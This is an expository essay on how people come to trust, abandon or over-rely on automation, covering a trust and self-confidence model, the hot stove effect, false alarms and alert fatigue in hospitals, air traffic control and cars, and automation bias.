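The threshold has a large effect on how closely use follows performance. Gao and Lee set it at 0.27. Suppose an operator's manual skill is 0.6. If the machine's capability stays constant and there is no noise, the preference eventually settles at the machine's capability minus 0.6. The operator therefore stays in whichever mode they were already using if the machine's capability is between 0.33 and 0.87. One operator could keep using a machine that is clearly worse than she is, while a colleague with the same skill ignores one that is clearly better, even if both have perfectly accurate beliefs.

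### How well the model fits

Gao and Lee tested the model on data from an earlier experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated orange juice plant in four-minute trials. Every trial began in automatic mode, and people could switch modes whenever they liked. Some heard continuous sounds that reflected the state of the plant, while others heard meaningless noise. Everyone had one series of trials in which the automatic control became increasingly faulty and another in which the manual control did, and half had the automatic faults first.

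Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators over 28 trials and compared their use of the automation with that of the real operators. The model explained 74%, 77%, 77% and 79% of the variance in the four combinations of sound and fault order. Gao and Lee chose the model's settings partly by searching for a good fit to the same data, so these figures don't measure how well it would predict a new group's behaviour.

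They also changed one setting at a time, using the condition with informative sound and manual faults first.

| Change to the settings | Variance in use explained |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Beliefs match capability at once (*b₁* = 1 instead of 2) | 80% |
| Operators can barely sense changes in capability (*b₁* = 100) | 35% |
| No inertia in trust or self-confidence (*s* = 1) | 77% |
| No threshold (*θ* = 0) | 6% |
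| A much higher threshold (*θ* = 0.7) | 4% |

The threshold is essential to the model, but removing inertia makes it only two percentage points worse. The data on use are therefore weak evidence for inertia in trust. The operators' own ratings are better evidence. The model's values for trust correlated with their average ratings at 0.73 to 0.90. Its values for self-confidence correlated at 0.82 or more, except in one condition where the correlation was 0.47. Gao and Lee attribute much of that low correlation to a single participant whose self-confidence collapsed when the faults began.

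The threshold matters so much because people usually spent either all or none of a trial in automatic control. The simulated operators switched back and forth constantly without a threshold, and never changed their first choice when it was very high.

In the simulation, the chance of using automatic control follows an S-shaped curve known as a logit function:

*y = 100 ÷ (1 + e^(−5.13 × (x + 0.09))),*

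where *x* is trust minus self-confidence and *y* is a percentage. If trust exceeds self-confidence by 0.3, the chance is 88%. If it falls short by 0.3, the chance is 25%. At equal levels it is 61%, because Gao and Lee gave their simulated operators a bias towards the machine, which the real ones also seemed to have. Earlier experiments with people had found curves of the same shape.

A gradual change in opinion can cause a sudden change in use. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) measured how much people would pay to use an AI tool that draws diagrams. The average bid was 27 cents among people who had seen the tool make one error, 24 cents after three errors and 21 cents after five. If the tool cost 25 cents, someone whose valuation fell from 27 cents to 24 would stop using it. The third error would then look decisive in sales figures, even though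 the average bid fell steadily.

### A machine that fails and recovers

In an example without noise, the operator's manual skill is 0.6, *s* is 0.5, the threshold is 0.27, and beliefs update at once. The machine's capability has been 0.9 for long enough that trust is also 0.9, so the preference starts at 0.3. A breakdown then reduces the machine's capability to 0.2. Somebody repairs the machine as soon as the operator stops using it.

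| Trial | Machine's capability | Trust | Preference | The operator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.300 | machine |
| 1st with the fault | 0.2 | 0.550 | −0.050 | machine |
| 2nd with the fault | 0.2 | 0.375 | −0.225 | machine |
| 3rd with the fault | 0.2 | 0.288 | −0.313 | switches to manual |
| 1st after the repair | 0.9 | 0.594 | −0.006 | manual |
| 2nd after the repair | 0.9 | 0.747 | 0.147 | manual |
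| 3rd after the repair | 0.9 | 0.823 | 0.223 | manual |
| 4th after the repair | 0.9 | 0.862 | 0.262 | manual |
| 5th after the repair | 0.9 | 0.881 | 0.281 | switches to machine |

The operator stops using the machine on the third trial and goes back to it on the fifth trial after the repair. Going back takes longer because the repaired machine is only 0.3 better than the operator, just above the threshold for switching, while the broken machine was 0.4 worse. If the repair had restored the machine to 0.85 instead of 0.9, the operator would never have gone back to it.

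With some machines, operators can see how well the machine is doing even while working by hand. Gao and Lee give the example of an air traffic controller's radar display, which stays visible even if the controller doesn't act on it. With other machines, people can judge performance only by using them. Gao and Lee's example is a photocopier's automatic sorting function.

Suppose the machine in the example is of the second kind. When the operator leaves, their belief about its capability is 0.2. No new evidence arrives after that, and the belief drifts back towards its starting value, say 0.9. With *b₀* at 50, the operator returns on trial 157, and would do so whether or not the machine had been repaired. If the starting belief was 0.87 or lower, the operator never returns.

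The exact number is uncertain. With *b₀* at 10, the operator would return on trial 32, and Gao and Lee's data give little basis for choosing between values. Setting it at 50 improved the fit by 5% in one condition and made no difference in the other three. Noise would also bring some operators back sooner by chance, and once back they would see that the machine worked. But whatever the exact number, the operator returns to the first kind of machine because it has recovered, and to the second because a memory has faded.

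Gao and Lee think this difference may explain some conflicting results. In the 1992 pasteuriser experiment, trust did not fully recover after the pump improved, while other studies found that people promptly resumed using automation once it worked again. The explanation is plausible, though the studies also differed in other ways.

The model also explains why some people keep using a faulty machine. If the operator's manual skill were 0.1, the broken machine would still be slightly better than working by hand, and the preference would never turn negative. Interviews reported in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) fit this pattern. Among participants who felt that AI let them do more, even consequential errors did not significantly change how they used it. One was a German lawyer who used chatbots for translation in her practice, although she found their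 wrong answers hard to tell from right ones. Continuing to use AI can be sensible for such people. But the finding covers only those who felt they had gained from AI, and people put off by errors would be less likely to report such a gain.

### The hot stove effect

An operator who has stopped using a faulty machine and can't see that it has been repaired will keep avoiding it. Researchers who study learning call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one.

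Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that people who repeat what has worked tend to correct their overestimates of an option but not their underestimates. Suppose a good machine gets three tasks in four right, a bad one gets one in four right, and people drop a machine that fails on its first two tasks. One in 16 users of the good machine will drop it, and they will go on thinking badly of it because they have stopped collecting evidence. One in 16 users of the bad machine will see it succeed twice and think well of it, but they will keep using it and soon find out how often it fails.

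People who stop using a machine after bad results don't find out whether it would have done better later, so they can end up with too low an opinion of machines without being prejudiced against them. Denrell and March offer this mechanism as an alternative to the usual explanations of why people and organisations avoid risky and new options, such as a dislike of uncertainty. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review of later work, applies it to mistrust. The review also explains that even a rational algorithm can have the same bias, because trying again has a downside and, after enough bad results, no longer seems worthwhile.

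The bias can also appear when people keep using an option but use it less because they think it inferior. Denrell extends the theory to this case in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a month still learns about it, but far more slowly than a colleague who asks ten a day.

Slower learning reduces the bias, according to Denrell and March, because a short run of bad luck then has less effect. Inertia slows learning in Gao and Lee's model. In the example above, a single bad trial lowers the preference to only −0.05, and the operator stays. Without inertia, the preference would fall to −0.4 and the operator would leave at once. But slow learners also stay longer with machines that really are bad.

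The effect has been easier to derive in theory than to demonstrate. In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis (2015) note that the classic version, with a single option that sometimes disappoints, is surprisingly difficult to produce in the laboratory. They found a related effect in an online game in which 101 players saw 16 varieties of cartoon bee and decided whether to harvest honey from each hive. Harvesting earned players 2 cents if the bees were friendly and cost them 10 cents if the bees were dangerous. A quarter of the varieties were dangerous, and players had to attend to two features at once, such as wings and stripes, to identify them.

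Half of the players learned what a hive contained only if they harvested from it, while the others always found out. In a test afterwards, the first group chose correctly 71.5% of the time and the second group 81.5%. Players in the first group had often learned to avoid every bee with one suspicious feature, including the harmless ones, and so never discovered their mistake. Something similar could happen to someone who sees a chatbot botch a calculation and stops using it for anything involving numbers.

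The players who learned only by harvesting also took more chances at the start, as if they valued the information. This curiosity protects people from the trap and may be one reason the classic effect is so hard to reproduce.

Distrust can lead people to learn more about a machine, as long as they keep it running. In the last experiment in John Lee's thesis, operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. An operator who distrusts a pump but leaves it on automatic will therefore be quick to notice an improvement. Distrust prevents this only when it leads people to switch the machine off or stop looking at it.

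Gao and Lee assumed that operators can judge their manual control only while they are using it. Someone who underestimates her own ability and leaves everything to the machine therefore never finds out that she is better than she thought, and she may also lose skill through lack of practice. In the orange juice experiment, people's self-confidence rose markedly when faults in the automation made them take over.

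### AI that improves after people have left

A pump that recovers is only as good as it was before, but the developer of an AI system may replace it with a much better one within months. Someone who tried the old version and gave up may have judged it correctly, but they will underestimate the new version if they assume it is the same, and they have no experience with it that would correct them. In Gao and Lee's model, their belief would at best drift back to what they expected before they tried the first version, however good the new one was.

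Real people who have stopped using a machine can still learn about it from the news, from colleagues who use the new version, or from finding it inside software they already have. When it is built into that software, they see its output without choosing to use it, so they should come back to it much sooner.

People may not regain trust in an automated aid even when they can see it improving. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people identify the dominant colour in an image, with recommendations from an aid whose reliability changed over 300 trials. For one group, reliability rose from 50% to 100%. Dalhousie University's *Most people don't trust automation*, an account of the study, reports that these users never regained trust and that their trust kept falling as the aid improved. Gao and Lee's model instead predicts that trust should slowly rise when people can see an aid getting better.

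One reason may be that failures affect trust more than successes do, whereas Gao and Lee's equations treat the two alike. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* lists this pattern as one of two main findings in this research. Another reason may be that the users got better at the task themselves or had stopped paying attention to the aid. The result also concerns trust, but people may start using a machine again before they say they trust it.

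A single bad answer does not appear to drive people away for good. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined what people did after an AI recommendation flatly contradicted something they were nearly sure of and they all but ignored it. On the next task, they changed their estimate in response to the AI 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in other cases. Most of this gap disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between people and rounds. People who ignored the AI after such an event were mostly people who tended to ignore it anyway.

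These experiments all kept participants in front of the machine. A direct test would follow people who had given up on an AI product and, after a much better version was released, record who came back, when and why. So far, the evidence that former users miss out on improved AI consists of a sound theory, results from a game about bees and one discouraging result about trust.

### Operators who hardly ever switch

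In a 1996 pasteuriser study, Muir and Moray found that operators' trust in the automation correlated strongly with their use of it. Trust fell at any sign of incompetence, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. These findings support the idea that people judge a machine by watching it and act on that judgement.

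Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated Muir and Moray's study in *Revisiting human-machine trust* and got different results, mainly about what trust depends on. Muir and Moray had found that it depends first on faith in how the machine will cope in future, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability. In the replication, dependability mattered most throughout. FORRT's atlas of replications records the attempt as a failure in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*.

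*A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) tested twelve students and analysed the nine who kept the plant from crashing. They ran it under nine combinations of errors in the pump and its display, four times each. The students used automatic control 64% of the time, compared with 12% for the operators in the original study. Trust and use were still correlated, but only at 0.31, so trust accounted for about a tenth of the variation in use.

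Three of the nine people never used automatic control and three always used it. Those six never changed their use, so a change in trust can't have led to a change in use. The errors also had little effect on average use of automatic control, which was 64% when everything worked and stayed between 60% and 68% under all eight combinations of errors.

This may be partly because the errors were small. The pump ran 10% too fast or varied slightly at random, and some students could not identify what was wrong. In interviews, the students said they had chosen automatic control because they found the task hard and expected better scores that way. This is what we would expect if people compare their trust in the machine with their confidence in themselves. Gao and Lee's model can also produce operators who never switch, if they start with a strong bias or have a high threshold. But because the model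 can describe both people who switch and people who don't, it is hard to prove wrong unless researchers measure the bias and the threshold beforehand.

In a larger experiment, people settled into fixed habits over time. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, gave 41 students 100 short trials in which they had to keep a drifting circle centred on one screen and look for people in photographs on another. They could see only one screen at a time. An automated aid announced "danger" or "safe". Its "danger" announcements were right 70% of the time and its "safe" announcements 84% of the time.

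The table shows how many students accepted the aid's announcements without checking the photographs in more than 90% of cases, and how many did so in less than 10%.

| | First 25 trials | Last 25 trials |
|---|---|---|
| "Danger": nearly always accepted unchecked | 4 | 16 |
| "Danger": hardly ever accepted unchecked | 19 | 15 |
| "Safe": nearly always accepted unchecked | 8 | 20 |
| "Safe": hardly ever accepted unchecked | 9 | 6 |

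By the end, 31 of the 41 students had an all-or-nothing response to "danger" and 26 had one to "safe". Schuler and Yang describe students at the low end as discarding the aid, but some of them may have checked the photographs and then agreed with the aid.

Most students settled on either accepting the aid's announcements or checking them, and few matched their reliance to the aid's accuracy. The group averages misleadingly suggest that each person did roughly match it, because students accepted 54% of the "danger" announcements and 65% of the "safe" ones without checking. The average rose because more students chose to rely on the aid.

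All 41 students had the same aid, so its performance can't explain why some ended up relying on it and others didn't. In Gao and Lee's model, the split would come from differences in skill, starting beliefs or the threshold. People may also learn in different ways. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) describes three types of people identified in earlier experiments: those who update their trust roughly as probability theory recommends, those whose trust swings widely, and those who hardly trust automation at all. A single set of equations with one value for inertia describes at most the first type well.

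### What people say and what they do

Researchers often measure trust with a questionnaire and hope that it predicts use. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested this on 17 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. In four trials of about five minutes each, the aviators had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and answer communications at the same time. They could hand any of these tasks to automation, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance dropped. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

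Before they started, the aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation, and after each trial they filled in another about this particular automation. Those who scored higher on the first also scored higher on the second, but neither score predicted how much they used the automation. Its reliability had no detectable effect on use either. Yet task scores were about one point higher for every additional 10% of the time that the automation was switched on.

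The aviators' use of automation varied widely by task. Of 68 trials, they chose to automate resource management in 59, tracking in 51, communications in 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were more likely to follow a prompt when they felt busier.

With 17 people, the study could have missed a moderate link between trust and use, and Ranes and colleagues acknowledge that 70% and 90% may both have seemed good enough. The questionnaire may also have been too general, because it covered the automation as a whole, while the aviators decided separately about each of four jobs. In the pasteuriser studies, where the link was stronger, operators rated their trust in the equipment they were controlling.

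The results conflict with Gao and Lee's model less than they seem to. Someone doing four things at once may do each of them badly. If an aviator's manual capability at tracking dropped to 0.3 under that pressure, automation at 0.7 and at 0.9 would both exceed it by more than the threshold of 0.27, and the aviator would use either one. People would hand over jobs that need constant attention first, and they would accept help more readily when their workload was heavier. But the study did not measure how well the aviators expected to do each job by hand, so it can't show whether self-confidence explains their choices where trust did not.

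## Why people stop heeding alarms

The aviators could hand a whole job to the automation, but an alarm's user still has to decide whether to act each time it sounds. People often decide not to, and this disuse can develop even when the alarm works exactly as designed.

### Why most alarms are false

The share of alarms that are true depends on three numbers. The base rate *b* is the share of all cases in which the danger is present. The hit rate *h* is the share of dangerous cases that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate *f* is the share of safe cases that do. True alarms therefore make up *b × h* of all cases and false alarms make up *(1 − b) × f*, so

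*share of alarms that are true = (b × h) ÷ [b × h + (1 − b) × f].*

Suppose a danger is present in 1 case in 1,000, and a detector catches 99% of dangers and flags 1% of safe cases. In 100,000 cases, we would expect the following:

| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No danger | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are real. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about 1 in 1,000 safe cases. Designers can usually reduce false alarms by making a detector less sensitive, but it then misses more dangers. Parasuraman and Riley attribute many false alarms to designers who ignore the base rate when they make this trade-off.

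It can still be worth answering alarms that are mostly false. If answering a false alarm costs *C*, and ignoring a true one costs *L* more than answering it, then answering pays on average when

*share true × L > share false × C.*

When 9% of alarms are real, *L* has to be at least ten times *C* for answering to be worthwhile. That condition is easy to meet if answering means glancing at a screen, but much harder if it means shutting down a factory.

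### Acting on alarms and relaxing in silence

Alarm researchers follow Joachim Meyer in distinguishing compliance from reliance. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance, which has a narrower sense here than in the rest of this subject, is taking no precautions while the alarm is silent. Too much reliance is called complacency. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning* that, in theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance and missed dangers should reduce only reliance. In the example above, someone who has given up on the alarm could still relax when it is silent, because silence is wrong only once in 98,902 cases.

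Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching for failures on a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Some had no alarm and some had a perfect one. The rest had an alarm that was right in 60% of trials. For some of these students it gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials, and for the others it missed 32 of 40 failures.

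Missed failures did not reduce compliance with alarms. Students whose alarm missed failures responded to true alarms in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm. Students who had heard many false alarms took 1.69 seconds, probably because they checked the gauge first.

But false alarms also damaged reliance. Even when the alarm was silent, students who got false alarms tracked the target worse than those with a perfect alarm, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. They were also worse at detecting failures than students with no alarm. Each group had only about eight students, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

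People may stop heeding alarms partly because they notice a false alarm at once but may never find out about a miss. Wiczorek and colleagues tested this by making the two errors equally obvious. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image they saw a red cue if the system detected a 3 or a green cue if it didn't, and afterward they got feedback. Students followed red cues to the same extent whether 75% or 95% of the green cues were correct. But when only 75% of the red cues were correct, they gave the green cues no detectable weight, even though 90% of those were correct. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear causing a miss more than a false alarm, so any loss of trust makes them unwilling to relax.

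### The cry-wolf effect

In the cry-wolf effect, people respond more slowly to alarms, or stop responding, because so many have been false. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton looked for this effect in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), which tested 138 students who did a demanding task while alarms went off. For each student, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded roughly as often as they expected alarms to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

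Matching, which means answering alarms only as often as they are true, is usually a poor policy. Suppose 75% of alarms are true, ignoring a true alarm is as bad as answering a false one, and people can't tell which alarms are true. Someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) found less matching. In their four experiments, 256 people worked in a simulated chemical plant where an alarm flagged containers of faulty product. They decided whether to send each container for rework while also doing arithmetic to order supplies. Manzey and colleagues kept the detector's hit rate at 80% and its false-alarm rate at 40%, and changed only the share of faulty containers. By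 the formula above, raising that share from about 5% to about 82% raises the share of alarms that are true from 10% to 90%. Workers in two plants could therefore correctly form opposite opinions of the same detector.

The 56 people in the first experiment had no way to check an alarm. The average response rate rose with the share of true alarms, as if people were matching one to the other, but by the second half 35 of the 56 were answering nearly all alarms or nearly none. Among the 35 people for whom at most half of the alarms were true, 16 ignored at least 90% of them. Ignoring alarms did not hurt these people's scores, and it was the best policy when most alarms were false. People in these groups also got more of their other work done.

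In this experiment, everyone trusted the green light when it was right at least 86% of the time, no matter how many of the alarms were false. This may be because they had nothing else to look at, whereas the students in Dixon and colleagues' study could always watch the gauge.

In the second experiment, 80 new participants could look up a container's true state, which took about eight seconds away from their other work. The cry-wolf effect almost vanished. Even when 90% of alarms were false, people checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. People whose alarms were 70% true did worse, at 82%, because they more often acted without checking. But checking left less time for other work. When at most half of the alarms were true, people completed about 61 supply orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

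Making each check take about 14 seconds hardly changed the pattern, and only three of 60 people ignored more than 80% of alarms. Adding a third task did affect how people responded, so a very busy operator may still ignore alarms that a less busy one would check.

### Is an aid below 70% reliability worse than none?

In a widely cited 2007 review, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon concluded that people tend to perform worse with an aid that is less than about 70% reliable than with no aid. Reliability here means the share of all cases, alarms and silences together, that the aid gets right. They took 35 comparisons between people with and without an imperfect aid, scored each by whether the aid significantly helped or hurt, and fitted a line relating these scores to reliability. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

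Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They used effect sizes instead of scores, with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, and got

*d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,*

where a positive *d* means that people did better with the aid. The line crosses zero at 65%, close to the original estimate, but the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only 24% of the variation in the effects.

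The evidence that unreliable aids do harm is also narrow. All the negative effects came from two studies by Dixon, Wickens and their colleagues, one of which is the published version of the joystick experiment. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a threshold. The task also seems to matter a great deal. People flying simulated drones performed worse with aids that were 64% reliable (*d* between −0.42 and −0.78), while an aid that was 67% reliable greatly helped people in a visual search (*d* of about 3).

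A threshold based on reliability makes little sense for rare dangers. The detector in the first example is 99% reliable although 91% of its alarms are false, and a broken detector that never sounded would be 99.9% reliable. Rein and colleagues had this problem with a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. The program met their 65% threshold if they counted all the pairs of aircraft it had rightly left unflagged, and fell short if they counted none of them. The share of alarms that are true, another possible measure, did not reliably predict whether an aid helped.

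The 70% figure is therefore a rough summary of a few laboratory tasks. A buyer would learn more by testing how well people do the actual job with and without the alarm.

### Drug alerts in hospitals

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, unusual doses and drugs that may interact. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of the interaction alerts and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of them. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

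A doctor can override an alert, which means going ahead with the prescription, without ignoring the warning. One of the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding was "Will monitor". The override rate counts doctors who took a drug interaction alert seriously, prescribing both drugs but ordering extra blood tests, along with doctors who picked "Will monitor" just to close the window.

Reviewers who went through patients' records often agreed with doctors' decisions to override alerts, but how often depended on the type of alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) covers 23 studies. Depending on the study, reviewers approved of 63% to 100% of overrides for allergy alerts, 27% to 88% for kidney function alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. The last range is so wide that the studies must have differed in their alerts, their standards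 or both.

Mistaken overrides can be dangerous. Becker's Hospital Review's *Inappropriate overriding of EHR alerts linked to 6-fold increase in adverse events* describes a study of 2,448 overridden alerts in six intensive care units. Reviewers judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate and about 450 inappropriate. According to CRICO, a malpractice insurer, the inappropriate ones were six times as likely to be associated with actual or potential harm from a drug. Serious harm may still be uncommon. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises an earlier study that reviewed more than 47,000 overridden alerts and identified seven adverse drug events.

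It is also unclear how much patients gain from the interaction alerts. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies with 43,413 patients that compared care with and without the alerts. The alerts had a modest effect on what doctors prescribed. The odds of the adverse interactions they targeted were 14% lower with the alerts, but the confidence interval runs from 44% lower to 34% higher, so the alerts may not have reduced these interactions at all.

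This makes a high override rate poor evidence that doctors are careless. It doesn't prove that the alerts are worthless, because even accurate alerts prevent little harm if doctors override most of them. Many of the overrides were probably correct, but a minority were dangerous mistakes. Hospitals could reduce the risk by removing the alerts that doctors rightly override, so that the rest stand out.

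### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

An air traffic controller's screen flashes when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close within the next two or three minutes. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of these conflict alerts were nuisances at US centres handling aircraft en route, and 44% at facilities handling traffic near airports. It also estimated that 91% of low-altitude warnings at the en-route centres were nuisances.

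False alarms alone may not produce the cry-wolf effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for the effect in radar records of 497 conflict alerts at five facilities, 47% of which were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to leave true alerts unanswered and no slower to respond, and aircraft there did not come too close more often. The study found no sign of a large effect, though a comparison of five facilities could miss a modest one.

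Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. A controller who does not respond to an alert may therefore have already dealt with the problem, and it would be wrong to count that inaction as disuse.

Controllers also have the radar picture, so they can check an alert quickly, much as participants could in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment. And some false alerts are useful. Rein and colleagues note that many controllers would want to watch two aircraft that were going to pass just outside the legal minimum distance. A doctor probably learns less from a tenth warning about a drug the patient has taken for years.

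In some places, nearly every alert is false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from upper airspace in western Africa over 11 months, and experts classified 313 as false. The paper attributes the false alerts partly to technical causes, which engineers may be able to fix. Until they do, ignoring the alerts would still be a mistake if missing a real conflict is more than about 157 times as bad as checking a false one. That is very likely when a check takes seconds and a collision could kill hundreds of people.

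### Lane warnings in cars

Drivers can switch off an alarm that annoys them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, has checked how many do so by inspecting cars brought to dealerships for service. In one survey around Washington, D.C., only 51% of the cars with lane-departure warning or prevention had it turned on. WTOP's *Study: DC-area drivers turned off by lane departure alerts* (2017) reports that drivers complained of false alerts caused by, for example, unclear lane markings, and that an IIHS manager thought the style of warning annoyed them.

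By 2024, the share of vehicles with lane departure prevention turned on had risen to 87%, in a sample of nearly 2,400, according to IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention*, which credits carmakers with largely solving the problem of annoying alerts. More drivers kept the systems on because they had become less unpleasant to use, whether or not they had also become better at detecting danger.

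The drivers who switched off their lane-departure warnings may have been making a mistake, since these systems could address up to 23% of fatal crashes involving passenger vehicles (Carrier Management, 2024). But very few drifts out of a lane end in a crash, so a driver may hear hundreds of alerts without ever needing one and can easily conclude that the system does nothing.

Lane systems have also had disappointing results so far, reducing insurance claims and police-reported crashes less than automatic emergency braking has. IIHS attributes this partly to drivers switching the systems off and partly to the kinds of crash involved, since minor front-to-rear collisions are much more common than the crashes lane systems address. If a system does prevent some fatal crashes, that benefit outweighs a few irritating beeps, and switching it off was probably a mistake for many drivers. The dealership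 surveys can't show how many drivers now benefit, because a driver who leaves the system on may still ignore it.

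## Why people follow machines that are wrong

Researchers have studied over-reliance on machines under two names, complacency and automation bias. Complacency can set in while an alarm is silent, and it can also lead a pilot to stop scanning the instruments because the autopilot has worked well for hours. Automation bias is following a machine's output instead of checking other evidence, as when a pharmacist dispenses the dose on the screen without reading the prescription.

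In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias and explained both in terms of attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. That makes complacency look less like laziness, since someone with several other tasks has to neglect one of them to watch the automation.

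### The emergency robot

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would still follow a robot that had failed in front of them. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey. A hidden researcher controlled the robot and, with some volunteers, first drove it into the wrong room, where it circled twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs.

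All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had watched it fail a few minutes earlier. In further trials, the researchers made the robot seem less reliable. An experimenter told several volunteers that it had broken down, according to Georgia Tech's account of the research, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* Some people followed the robot even when it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. Of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions and three left by the marked exit, according to figures Robinette gave to R&D World.

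The researchers had expected people to ignore a robot that had proved unreliable. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suspect the robot became an authority figure under the time pressure of the fire.

The experiment is an exception to the idea that people abandon machines that fail, but only 13 people in the main experiment had seen the robot fail. Even if one person in ten would refuse to follow such a robot, about a quarter of 13-person groups would contain no one who refused. Volunteers in a university study may also have guessed that the fire was staged, in which case following the robot would have seemed safe.

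### When checking pays

People who follow a wrong machine have often skipped a check that would have revealed the error. Skipping it can be sensible, because checks take time and most of them find nothing. On average, a check is worth making when

*error rate × chance of catching an error × loss from an error > cost of the check.*

Suppose an analyst uses a program to fill in spreadsheets. An error she misses leads to 60 minutes of rework. A check takes 3 minutes and catches 80% of errors, which she can then fix in no extra time. If the program is right 90% of the time, a check prevents an average of 4.8 minutes of rework (0.10 × 0.80 × 60), so she should do it. At 95%, a check prevents only 2.4 minutes of rework, which is less time than it takes, so she should skip it.

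| Program's accuracy | Expected cost without checking | Expected cost with checking | Better policy | Errors that slip through under that policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.0 minutes | 4.2 minutes | check | 2% of spreadsheets |
| 93% | 4.2 minutes | 3.8 minutes | check | 1.4% |
| 94% | 3.6 minutes | 3.7 minutes | don't check | 6% |
| 95% | 3.0 minutes | 3.6 minutes | don't check | 5% |
| 99% | 0.6 minutes | 3.1 minutes | don't check | 1% |

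A better program can therefore lead to more undetected errors. When its accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, the analyst misses errors in 5% of spreadsheets instead of 2%, and the program would have to reach 98% accuracy to return that share to 2%. She is still better off, because her expected time lost falls from 4.2 minutes to 3. A manager who counted only the wrong outputs the analyst accepted would think she had become careless.

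But the analyst can also skip checks that she should make. If she believes that the 90% program is 95% accurate, she will stop checking and lose an average of 6 minutes per spreadsheet instead of 4.2. She may take a long time to discover her mistake if the errors surface months later.

Skipping the check can also benefit the analyst while harming someone else. If only 10 of the 60 minutes of rework fall on her and the rest on a colleague, checking even the 90% program saves her less than a minute, so she has no selfish reason to do it. Michigan's benefit-fraud system is an extreme example, because the people it wrongly accused bore much of the loss.

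Courts can make a company bear the loss when its chatbot misleads a customer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible, even though correct information was available elsewhere on its website. Such rulings give companies a reason to check their chatbots' answers.

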